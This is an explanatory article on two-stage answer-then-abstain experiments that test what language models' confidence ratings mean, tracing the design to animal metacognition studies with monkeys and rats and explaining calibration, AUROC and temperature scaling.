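# Answer-then-abstain experiments: a two-stage test of confidence in language models, adapted from animal research

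## What an answer-then-abstain experiment is

An answer-then-abstain experiment tests what a language model's stated confidence means. A language model is a program that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. In the experiment, the model first answers a question and rates how likely its answer is to be correct. It gets the option to withhold the answer and say "I don't know" only after it has given the rating. The experimenter then compares how well the rating predicted whether the answer was correct with how well it predicted whether the model kept the answer. Kumaran (2026) ran this test in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapting it from experiments in which rats and monkeys make a choice and then either wait for its reward or give it up.

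### One trial

Most of the questions come from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that the researchers turned into multiple choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are 1) Linus Pauling, 2) Michael Sugeno, 3) Kazuo Tanaka and 4) Golden Gate. Option 2 is correct, although the winner's first name is actually Michio. A language model wrote the wrong options to range from plausible (Kazuo Tanaka) to absurd (Golden Gate).

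The opening prompt demands a single digit and nothing else. Suppose the model outputs 3, for Tanaka.

A separate call then gives the model the question, the options and its answer, and requests one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Suppose the model outputs "Highly likely", which stands for a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. These two calls make up the *answer stage*, and neither mentions abstaining.

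The *decision stage* uses a fresh prompt containing the question, the options and the earlier answer, but not the confidence rating. The model must output A to *commit*, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or B to *abstain*, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". If the model outputs A in this example, the data for the trial are a confidence of 0.85 (the middle of the label's range), an incorrect answer and a decision to commit.

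The all-or-nothing choice between answering and abstaining is a simplification. Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey of abstention research, *Know Your Limits*, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and counts hedged and self-contradictory replies as partial abstention. An experiment that has to score thousands of decisions is better off without these partial cases.

### Two readings of the rating

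The obvious reading of the 0.85 is that it estimates the chance that "Tanaka" is correct. This is how Kumaran defines confidence in general, and it is what the model is prompted to give. If that reading is right, low ratings should go together with abstention only because low-rated answers are more often wrong.

The rival reading is that the rating reflects *readiness to commit*, meaning whatever internal state makes the model likely to submit its answer rather than abstain. That state could be fairly loosely related to whether the answer is correct. The 0.85 would then predict the model's choice of A in the last prompt well, even though it was a poor guide to who won the award.

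These readings are impossible to distinguish on most trials, because models abstain more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Anything that predicts correctness will therefore predict the decision to some extent, and vice versa. The informative trials are those where the decision doesn't match the answer's correctness, as with Tanaka, or when the model withholds a correct answer. Across many such trials, Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran does not conclude that the rating "isn't confidence", since a bad subjective estimate is still a subjective estimate.

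The difference matters because people act on these ratings. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that people rely heavily on how a model words its uncertainty, and that models seem reluctant to express any. Software also relies on confidence. According to Wen and colleagues, the usual way to make a system abstain is to estimate its confidence in each answer and block those for which it falls below a threshold.

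A company might send customers every answer that a model rates above 80% and send the rest to a human checker. If the rating estimates correctness, the checker receives most of the errors. If it mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, customers receive wrong answers that the model was ready to commit to, and the checker spends time on correct answers that the model was inclined to withhold.

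### The two main studies

Most of the evidence comes from two Google DeepMind papers, one by Kumaran and colleagues and one by Kumaran alone. In the first, released in March 2026 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether models use confidence at all when they abstain. Their answer stage is the one described above, but their decision stage poses the question again with a fifth option for not answering, so the model never sees its earlier choice. In the second, from June 2026, Kumaran introduced the prompt that displays the earlier answer. He took the link between confidence and abstention as given and investigated what sort of signal the confidence is.

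The March paper covers only non-reasoning models, which output an answer straight away. The June paper adds reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For these models, both the confidence prompt and the decision prompt include those steps alongside the answer.

Both papers measure a model's confidence in two ways. They ask the model to state its confidence, and they estimate it from the probabilities the model uses to pick its words.

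### Confidence from token probabilities

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Before producing each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When the model must answer with a single digit, the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" for that token form a distribution over the four options. The chosen digit's share is a measure of the model's confidence that doesn't require the model to state how confident it is.

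Raw token probabilities tend to be much too high. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less accurate as forecasts, possibly because the programs that grade responses during this training give confident ones higher scores.

*Temperature scaling* corrects the excess with a single number. The experimenter divides each option's log-probability by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

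$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the log-probability of option $j$, and $c$ is the option the model chose. If there are only two options and their log-probabilities differ by 4.1, the odds on the favourite are $e^{4.1}$, or about 60 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature of 4.1 shrinks the difference to 1 and the odds to $e$, or about 2.7 to 1. The favourite stays the same, but its probability drops to 73%.

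Both papers use that temperature, 4.1, for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. To find it, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 separate questions and looked for the temperature at which confidence best matched the rate of correct answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The best match was at 3.4 or higher for every non-reasoning model in the June paper and at 29.3 for DeepSeek in the March paper, so these models were all badly overconfident in their raw probabilities. The rescaled figure is called the *calibrated token probability*.

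It works less well for reasoning models. Their written steps have usually determined the final digit before they produce it, so the digit's probability is near 100% whether or not the steps were sound. Kumaran instead takes the reading at or shortly before the end of the steps, and treats the result as only a partial reference.

### Confidence in words

*Verbal confidence* is the model's statement of how likely its answer is to be correct. It can be one of the ten labels or a whole number from 0 to 100. The model generates it as ordinary text, in response to a prompt that contains its earlier answer. The statement need not agree with the token probabilities, and it often doesn't. In the March paper, the correlation between verbal confidence and calibrated token probability was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the model.

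Verbal confidence is useful because anyone can get it by asking the model. Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities, and Kumaran notes that for many widely used models, verbal confidence is the only measure available. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes these statements of confidence as mostly overconfident, and Steyvers and Peters report that measures based on token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

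### Calibration and discrimination

"Overconfident" and "bad at separating right from wrong" are different faults, and the whole experiment depends on keeping them apart.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and its rate of correct answers. Of the answers a model rates at 80%, 80% should be right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, the experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

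*Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate one group of answers from another, whatever their absolute values. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings have perfect discrimination, since they identify every error, but terrible calibration. Conversely, a model that is right 64% of the time and rates every answer at 64% has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Servajean and Servajean write that poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, while zero discrimination means the score carries no information.

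Calibration is also much easier to fix than discrimination. Anyone with enough graded answers can measure how often the ones rated "Highly likely" are correct and relabel the scale to match. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o's verbal confidence and cut its ECE from 0.266 to 0.001. Discrimination did not change and was still barely above chance, because relabelling cannot move a right answer ahead of a wrong one that the model rated higher.

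### AUROC by hand

Both papers measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other.

Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are correct, with ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with ratings of 0.7 and 0.5. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher rating. There are six such pairs here, and the correct answer is rated higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half, which matters with a ten-label scale, where ties are common. AUROC is 1 if every correct answer is rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 on average if the ratings are guesses.

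AUROC can also compare the ratings of answers the model commits to with those of answers it withholds. If the model commits to the three answers rated 0.7 or higher and abstains on the other two, there are six pairs of one committed and one withheld answer, and the committed answer has the higher rating in all six. The AUROC for the decision is therefore 1.0, compared with 0.83 for correctness from the same five ratings. The two scores are on the same scale, even if the model abstains on a tenth of the questions and gets half of all the questions wrong.

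For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, Kumaran reports an AUROC for correctness of 0.742 with calibrated token probability and 0.587 with labelled verbal confidence. This means that token probability is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three times in four, while the verbal rating is higher about six times in ten. The corresponding ECEs are 0.019 and 0.244, but only the token probabilities were corrected using separate questions, so the AUROCs give a fairer comparison.

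Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling cannot affect AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidence values. This is true with two answer options but can fail with four. Suppose that on one question the chosen option has one rival 2 log-units behind and two others 20 behind, while on another question all three rivals are 3.2 behind. The raw confidences are 88% and 89%, but at a temperature of 4.1 they become 61% and 42%, which reverses their order. This problem does not affect verbal confidence, and how much it shifts the published figures is unclear because the March paper omits the unscaled AUROCs on the grounds that they would be identical to the scaled ones.

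Servajean and Servajean raise the broader objection that AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task. A model that is good at the task has more information to base its ratings on, so it can get a higher AUROC without being any better at judging itself. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology, which is the level of task skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual skill shows how much of the available information the ratings use. When the task was to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's skill was more than double that of two other models, but its advantage on this ratio was too small to be conclusive in practice.

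This objection is strongest when someone compares different models, or the same model on different tasks. Kumaran mainly compares signals within one model on one set of trials, so the questions are equally hard for every signal. Researchers also typically apply meta-d′ to tasks with two possible answers, but the trials here have four options, ten, or none.

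## The animal experiments behind the design

An animal cannot rate its confidence on a scale, so experimenters infer it from what the animal is willing to give up. Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, argue that the behaviour of trained animals offers a way to study subjective confidence without self-report. In an *opt-out task*, the animal can skip a test and take a guaranteed reward that is smaller or less attractive. In a *post-decision wager*, it answers first and then stakes something, often its time, on having been right.

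### Declining a test

According to Crystal's *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019), Hampton's 2001 experiment on monkeys' memory became the model for opt-out tasks. (Metacognition is knowledge of one's own mental processes.) A rhesus monkey saw a clip-art image on a touchscreen and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. In the test, it had to pick out that image from among others. A correct choice earned a food it liked, and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test always earned a less preferred food. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

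The monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the image. They also scored higher on tests they had chosen to take than on forced ones, especially after long delays.

The experiments include forced tests because a declined test produces no answer, so the experimenter can't check whether the monkey would have got it wrong. Forced tests include trials the monkey would have declined, so they show how accurate it is when it can't be selective.

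Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests it scores 70%, which is the 60% it remembers plus a quarter of the remaining 40%. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it scores 100% on chosen tests. If it declines 40% of tests at random, it still scores 70% on the ones it chooses. The gap between chosen and forced tests depends on how well the monkey picks out the trials it would have failed.

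This comparison is convincing only among tests of equal difficulty. A monkey that declined every test after a long delay and took every test after a short one would also do better on chosen tests overall, even if it never consulted its memory when deciding.

Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted Hampton's design for rats. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 seconds or more). Before the response levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it. A correct lever press earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy fell near the boundary, and it fell further on tests they could not decline than on tests they chose to take. The published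 results come from only three rats.

In both experiments, animals received food for declining, so they could learn to decline as another way to get fed. Beran and colleagues (2006) tried to avoid this problem in a task where rhesus monkeys judged the number of dots in an array. Crystal explains that experiments of this kind avoid rewarding the decline response directly. They also delay and shuffle the rewards for the main task, so the animal cannot easily connect a reward with a particular stimulus.

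### A sure reward after the evidence

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, moved the offer to a later point in the trial. Two rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. Some dots moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random. After a delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, the monkey looked at one of two targets to report the direction, and a correct report earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at this target earned a drink about 80% as large, whichever way the dots had moved.

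The monkeys could not know whether the third target would appear, so they had to work out the direction on every trial. For this reason, Kiani and Shadlen call the task a form of post-decision wagering. It is still an opt-out task in one important respect, because a monkey that takes the sure reward never reports a direction.

The monkeys took the sure reward more often when few dots moved together or the display was brief. At almost every motion strength and duration, they were also more accurate when they declined the sure reward than when it was unavailable. This accuracy difference also appeared in a subset of trials that repeated identical dot patterns. A monkey following the rule "opt out when the motion is weak" would treat identical patterns alike and gain no accuracy from opting out. The monkeys must have used something that varied between viewings, such as how clearly they had perceived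 the motion.

Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region where activity builds up as a monkey gathers evidence for one direction. Before the sure target appeared, firing rates were closer to the middle of their range on trials where the monkey later took the sure reward. To check whether weak motion alone explained this, they subtracted each neuron's average response to each motion strength and direction. The remaining activity, called the *residual*, still predicted whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

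Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, altered the evidence itself. While a monkey watched the dots, they passed a weak current through neurons that respond to motion in one direction. The monkey then behaved as if more dots had been moving that way. It reported that direction more often, and it chose the sure reward less often when the dots really were moving in that direction and more often when they were moving in the opposite one. Across sessions, the sizes of the shifts in reports and in opting out had a correlation of 0.87.

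The monkeys did not take the sure reward more often overall when the weak current was on, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong with the evidence. At ten times the current, which excites neurons with many different preferred directions, they became less accurate and took the sure reward on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

These results show that an animal's confidence can accurately reflect its evidence and still be a poor predictor of whether its answer is correct. The weak current made the monkeys more confident in one answer whether or not it was correct.

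### Betting after the choice

The experimenter has to let the animal answer first to get both an answer and a bet on every trial. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace did this with rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw six pictures, picked out the one that reappeared in a set of nine, and then touched a high-confidence or a low-confidence icon. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon earned a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

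Rats can show confidence in a choice by waiting for its reward. Kepecs and colleagues (2008) had rats judge which of two odours dominated a mixture, then either stay for a delayed reward or give up and start a new trial. Recordings from the study showed that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards, carry information about confidence.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) replaced the yes-or-no measure of staying or leaving with a graded one, how long the rat waited. Each of ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours in proportions from 80:20 to 50:50, then went to a left or right port to indicate the stronger odour. After a correct choice, water arrived at a random time between 0.5 and 8 seconds later. After a wrong choice, no water came and no signal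 marked the error, so the rat had to decide when to give up.

When a rat chooses correctly, the water arrives and ends its wait, so ordinary correct trials don't show how long the rat would have stayed. Lak and colleagues therefore withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials. They took their waiting-time data from these trials and from all error trials.

### How long a rat should wait

Lak and colleagues worked out how long an ideal rat would wait. Let $C$ be its confidence when it enters the port, meaning its probability of having chosen correctly. If the choice was correct, the water is about equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a rate of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is 1.5 seconds. (This ignores the minimum and maximum delays.) The longer the rat waits without water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. By Bayes' theorem, after $t$ seconds its confidence has dropped to

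$$C_t = \frac{C e^{-t/\tau}}{1 - C + C e^{-t/\tau}}$$

At that point it can expect water at a rate of $C_t/\tau$. It should leave when this falls to $\kappa$, the rate at which it could earn rewards by starting new trials. Solving for the time gives

$$\text{waiting time} = \tau \left[ \ln\frac{C}{1-C} + \ln\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau} \right]$$

Suppose the rat could earn a reward every 7.5 seconds elsewhere, so $\kappa\tau$ is 0.2. It should wait 2.7 seconds if it starts out 60% confident and 5.4 seconds if it starts out 90% confident. In both cases, it leaves when its confidence has dropped to 20%.

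The level of confidence that a five-second wait indicates depends on what else the rat could be doing. But if $\kappa$ stays the same, a longer wait always means higher confidence. Experimenters can therefore compare waits within a session even if they don't know how much a rat values its time.

### Turning off the orbitofrontal cortex

Lak and colleagues then tested whether the orbitofrontal cortex is needed for the choice, the bet or both. They injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into this region in four rats. On other days the same rats received salt water or no injection.

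The drug did not change how accurately the rats judged odours or how long they waited on average. But they waited less than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors, so their waiting times became a worse guide to whether they were right. A general loss of patience or motivation would have shortened both kinds of wait.

Five other rats provided an unplanned comparison because the tubes that delivered the drug had missed the target. In two of them, the tubes were close to the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and the drug made odour judgements worse. In the other three, the tubes were too far to the side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting.

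These findings are compatible with those of Fetsch and colleagues, even though Fetsch's study ties confidence to the choice and this one separates them. The brain could use the same evidence for both, but need a further step to turn it into a bet. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together and passes the result to the orbitofrontal cortex, but their experiment can't show whether this region computes confidence or only uses it.

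Later work suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex's role isn't limited to smell. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that a true confidence signal should appear whatever the source of the information and should guide more than one behaviour. They report such signals in single orbitofrontal neurons.

### Betting on a memory

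Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, extended time bets to memory. On each trial, two of six ports on a branching track lit up, and the rat had to go to the one it had visited less recently. It then held its nose in the port for as long as it liked. If the choice was correct, a longer stay earned a larger drink, from about 60 microlitres for the shortest stay to 300 for a ten-second stay. A wrong choice earned nothing, so the time spent waiting was wasted.

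Since the rat decides when to collect, every trial yields a complete bet, and the experimenters don't have to withhold any rewards. But they must set the payoffs carefully, because rats prefer small rewards now to larger ones later, which discourages long bets whatever the rat remembers. For bets of up to 2.2 seconds, Joo and colleagues countered this by making the reward grow faster than the waiting time.

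The four rats chose correctly on 80.2% of trials and waited an average of 1.45 seconds longer when they were right. Waiting time predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74. The time they took to choose explained less than 10% of the variation in waiting time. This suggests that they were judging their memory and not just timing their own hesitation, which could also have predicted correctness because quick choices are often correct. The main reservation is that the researchers picked these four from thirty rats after preliminary screening, so other rats may not do as well.

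Monkeys can make the same kind of bet. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, monkeys chose a picture in both perceptual and memory tasks, then kept pressing it for as long as they were willing to wait.

### Why a graded bet is better than an opt-out

*A computational framework for the study of confidence*, a later version of Kepecs and Mainen's article, rates graded bets placed after the choice as the best available measure of confidence. Lak and colleagues, including Kepecs and Mainen, explain why.

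Opt-outs are hard to interpret because each trial yields either an answer or a refusal. An animal might refuse because it is inattentive or unmotivated at that moment, and there is no answer to show whether it had any idea of the correct one. Komura and colleagues (2013) found that monkeys opted out more often after the researchers inactivated the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, although the monkeys categorised stimuli as well as before. They could have lost confidence, but as Lak and colleagues point out, they could also have been less attentive or less willing to take risks.

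Having the animal make a yes-or-no bet after its choice ensures that every trial has an answer, but the rewards must be well chosen. The animal will always take the safe option if its reward is too large and never take it if the reward is too small. The right size depends on how the animal values rewards and losses, which the experimenter doesn't know. Measuring how long the animal will wait for a reward avoids the need for a single cut-off and distinguishes slight doubt from serious doubt.

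Even with the best of these measures, a rat's waiting time is both its confidence report and its decision about whether to stick with its choice, so experimenters have no separate rating to compare with the decision. A language model can give a confidence rating separately from its decision.

### What confidence should look like

A rat might wait longer only because the odour was easy to identify. To rule this out, experimenters need to know how the effects of confidence would differ from those of ease. Lak and colleagues derived three signatures of confidence from a simple model of noisy perception and found all three in their rats. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) then proposed a general account of these signatures of *statistical decision confidence*, the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence for it.

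Suppose an animal must judge whether a stimulus is to the right or the left of a boundary. The stimulus is a distance $d$ to the right, measured in units of the animal's perceptual noise. The animal perceives it at $x = d + z$, where $z$ is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It answers "right" if $x$ is positive and "left" if $x$ is negative.

The animal knows $x$ but not $d$. If stimuli at every distance are equally common, the probability that its answer is correct is

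$$C = \Phi(|x|)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $x = 0$ the animal is 50% confident. At one unit from the boundary, on either side, it is 84% confident.

If confidence is the probability of being correct, it should by definition be perfectly calibrated across all stimuli taken together. Accuracy should therefore rise with waiting time, even though waiting time is not itself a probability. In Lak and colleagues' rats, accuracy rose from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest.

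Confidence should also predict accuracy when the stimulus stays the same. For a stimulus at distance $d$, the chance that a choice based on $x$ is correct works out as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d|x|}}$$

For stimuli of the same difficulty ($d = 1$), the animal's choice has a 73% chance of being correct when it perceives the stimulus half a unit from the boundary, and a 98% chance when it perceives the stimulus two units away. An animal that bet according to the stimulus's true difficulty would bet the same amount in both cases. Among trials with the same moderately difficult odour mixture, all ten rats were more accurate when they waited longer.

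The remaining signature is less intuitive. As the stimulus gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The model gives these averages:

| Distance from the boundary ($d$) | Accuracy | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 64% |

Confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials because a stronger stimulus usually appears further from the boundary. For a strong stimulus, such as $d = 2$, the noise must exceed two units in the opposite direction to push $x$ across the boundary and cause an error. Noise that large is rare, and much larger noise is rarer still, so most of these errors land just on the wrong side, where confidence is low. A weak stimulus needs only a small push, so ordinary noise can carry $x$ well into the wrong side and produce a fairly confident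 error.

Lak and colleagues' rats waited longer on easy odour mixtures than on hard ones when they were right, but less long when they were wrong. If their waiting had depended only on how easy the mixture was, they would have waited longest on easy mixtures in both cases.

The top row of the table contains another prediction, that confidence averages 75% when the stimulus favours neither answer, even though the animal is right only half the time. Confidence is this high because the animal doesn't know that the stimulus is neutral, and noise usually makes it appear to favour one side. The animal's underconfidence on strong stimuli offsets its excess confidence on these trials.

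Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) looked for the signatures in people. Kepecs concludes in Neuroscience News' *Brains Use Statistics to Calculate Confidence and Make Decisions* that the human feeling of confidence is based on statistical computations like those a computer would perform.

### When the signatures mislead

Adler and Ma (2018) argue that these signatures are neither necessary nor sufficient for an observer's confidence to be perfectly rational. They focus on the 75% average and the opposite trends for correct answers and errors.

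The 75% average depends on the noise being small compared with the range of stimuli. If the noise is much larger than every stimulus's distance from the boundary, a rational animal will learn that its perceptions are nearly uninformative, and its confidence will stay near 50% even when a stimulus seems far to one side.

The opposite trends can fail when the categories overlap, because confidence can then rise with the strength of the stimulus even on errors. Suppose someone has to guess from height alone whether a stranger is a man or a woman. They will guess "man" for a very tall woman, and the taller she is, the more confident they will be. Their confidence is reasonable given her height, but the evidence is misleading on these trials. In the odour task, errors come instead from noise inside the animal.

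An animal could also show the opposite trends without computing a probability, because the explanation above requires only that confidence increase with perceived distance from the boundary. An animal that waited one second for every unit of distance would show the same trends, even if its waits corresponded to no sensible estimate of its chances. The signatures are therefore good evidence against bets based on difficulty alone, but much weaker evidence that the animal calculates how likely it is to be right. Adler and Ma think the way to establish this may be to compare how well competing models fit the full data.

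### Could simple learning explain it?

Crystal once took his rat experiment with Foote as evidence that rats know when they don't know. He later changed his mind, because computer models with no ability to monitor themselves produced the same results.

In a model by Smith and colleagues (2008), each possible response has a strength, and the simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest. As noises get longer, the "short" lever response gets weaker and the "long" lever response gets stronger. Declining has the same strength for every noise because it always earns the same reward. Near the boundary between short and long, both lever responses are weaker than declining, so the animal declines. It therefore avoids difficult tests, and it is more accurate on the tests it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take.

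Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals*, got similar results from a model based on payoffs. Their simulated rat perceives the length of the noise imperfectly, estimates how much food each response will bring, and picks the most rewarding one. With Foote and Crystal's payoffs, a rat that maximised pellets would have no reason to decline, because even a blind guess between two levers earns three pellets on average, the same as declining.

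Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore assumed that each extra pellet is worth less to the rat than the one before. In the version that best fitted the data, the value of a reward is the number of pellets raised to the power 0.46. Three pellets are then worth 73% as much as six, so the rat declines whenever its chance of success is below 73%.

The simulated rats were more accurate on chosen tests at every level of difficulty, but the real rats had this advantage only on the hardest tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues consider this mismatch irrelevant to their main point, that a model without self-monitoring can pass the usual tests for it. Le Pelley (2012, 2014) made the same case with a model of associative learning that also reproduced Hampton's monkey results. According to Crystal, the model by Smith and colleagues can even account for the experiments that delayed and shuffled the rewards.

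Some researchers still think monkeys introspect. Hampton (2019) holds that part of their metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories, and notes that they keep declining appropriately in new versions of the tests. For example, they tend to decline when the experimenter has shown them nothing to remember. Crystal replies that the simple models predict this too, since an absent memory and a faded one both leave the test responses weak.

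Kiani and Shadlen's repeated dot patterns show that the monkeys were not just avoiding particular stimuli. These results also leave open whether the monkeys knew anything about their own minds. In these models, the animal responds to its noisy impression of a stimulus, which varies between viewings even when the stimulus is the same. A monkey could therefore learn to avoid faint impressions without any such knowledge.

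Jozefowiez and colleagues' model is a strong objection to the claim that rats reflect on their own knowledge, but a much weaker one to using their choices to measure how likely they are to be right. The simulated rat estimates the payoff of pressing "short" by calculating the probability that the noise was short, given how long it seemed. If the rat is about to press that lever, this is the probability that it is correct, which is what Lak and colleagues call confidence. The model therefore uses confidence in this statistical sense, without self-awareness.

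### Caution about losses

Bets also depend on how the bettor feels about losing. Persaud and colleagues (2007) proposed using bets to measure conscious awareness in people, reasoning that someone who can identify a faint stimulus but isn't aware of seeing it won't know when to bet high. Schurger and Sher (2008) objected that a person who is aware of the stimulus may still bet low because of *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* also warns that people's responses to gains and losses can confound the measure.

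Suppose people can bet £1 or £10 at even odds on each answer. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should bet £10 whenever they are more than 50% confident. Someone for whom losses weigh $\lambda$ times as much as gains should bet £10 only when their confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If they mind losses twice as much, that threshold is 67%, so they bet £1 on every answer they are 60% sure of, and an experimenter could mistake their caution for a lack of awareness.

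Animals in these experiments mostly lose time and miss out on rewards, but they can still be cautious. The rats that took three guaranteed pellets over a better-than-even chance of six may have been as confident as bolder rats but less willing to gamble.

Waiting times are less vulnerable. In Lak and colleagues' formula, the value a rat places on its time appears only in the second term. A rat that values its time more shortens every wait by the same number of seconds, as long as none of its waits reaches zero. The AUROC doesn't change because the waits stay in the same order.

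This protection depends on the rat's patience staying constant. If the rat grows impatient as the session goes on, it may wait longer after a doubtful choice early on than after a confident one near the end. Lak and colleagues found that average waits did not change over a session in any of the ten rats. Many of the rats waited a little longer on a trial if they had got the previous one right, but their waits still depended on confidence just as strongly.

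## Choosing when the model may abstain

An experimenter who wants a language model to answer a question, rate its confidence and decide whether to abstain has to choose the order of these steps. If the model abstains before answering, there is no answer to score. And if it knows about the option to abstain when it rates its confidence, the rating may already reflect the decision it is supposed to predict.

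### Abstaining as one more option

The simplest method is to list abstention alongside the answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with option 5 in their March 2026 study. As in the animal opt-out tasks, the experimenter doesn't learn which answer the model would have given when it outputs 5.

Kumaran and colleagues first ran the same questions without option 5, the option to abstain, which gave them an answer and a confidence for every question, including those the model later abstained on. Hampton's forced tests served the same purpose with monkeys, but he could compare forced and chosen tests only as groups, because a monkey can't take the same test twice in the same state of mind. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so the experimenter can pair two attempts at the same question.

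A bigger problem is that option 5 competes directly with the answers. Suppose a model gives option 5 a pre-softmax score of 2 on every question. On an easy question, its top answer scores 3 and the others score 0, so it answers. On a hard question, its top answer scores 1.2 and the others score 1, so it abstains. In the earlier run without option 5, those scores would have given confidences of 87% and 29%. Confidence therefore predicts abstention, even though the model never assessed its confidence. The simulated rats of Smith and colleagues declined difficult tests in the same way. Abstention is still a usable sign of uncertainty in such cases.

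### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, let models pass each question to a teammate instead of saying "I don't know". In this Delegate Game, the model is told to maximise the team's number of correct answers. It first sees a constructed record of 50 earlier questions, which shows whether the teammate got each one right but not whether the model did.

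These rules determine when the model should abstain, whereas an unrewarded "I don't know" option does not. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever it is more than 40% likely to be correct.

Ackerman chose a game because models have learned from so much human writing that they can produce convincing introspective prose without introspecting. Ackerman estimated each model's uncertainty from a baseline test, in which it answered all the questions without a teammate, rather than asking it to rate its confidence. The questions were 447 hard science questions from a collection called GPQA and 500 factual ones from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models came from six companies and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.

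A model could do well by delegating questions that merely look hard, just as a rat could learn to avoid certain noises. Ackerman therefore controlled for the following cues:

- the subject of the question, and either its difficulty as rated by people (GPQA) or the type of answer it required (SimpleQA)
- its length and its share of non-alphabetic characters
- where token probabilities were available, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right

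The main measure was the partial correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, meaning the correlation left after removing what these cues predict. Many models had a significant positive result, and newer ones generally did better. But the highest value among 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the remaining variation in decisions, and few models succeeded on all four sets.

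Correctness is a harsh standard here because a model might follow its internal confidence and still score poorly if that confidence is often wrong. Ackerman therefore also used *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the options in the baseline test. On multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

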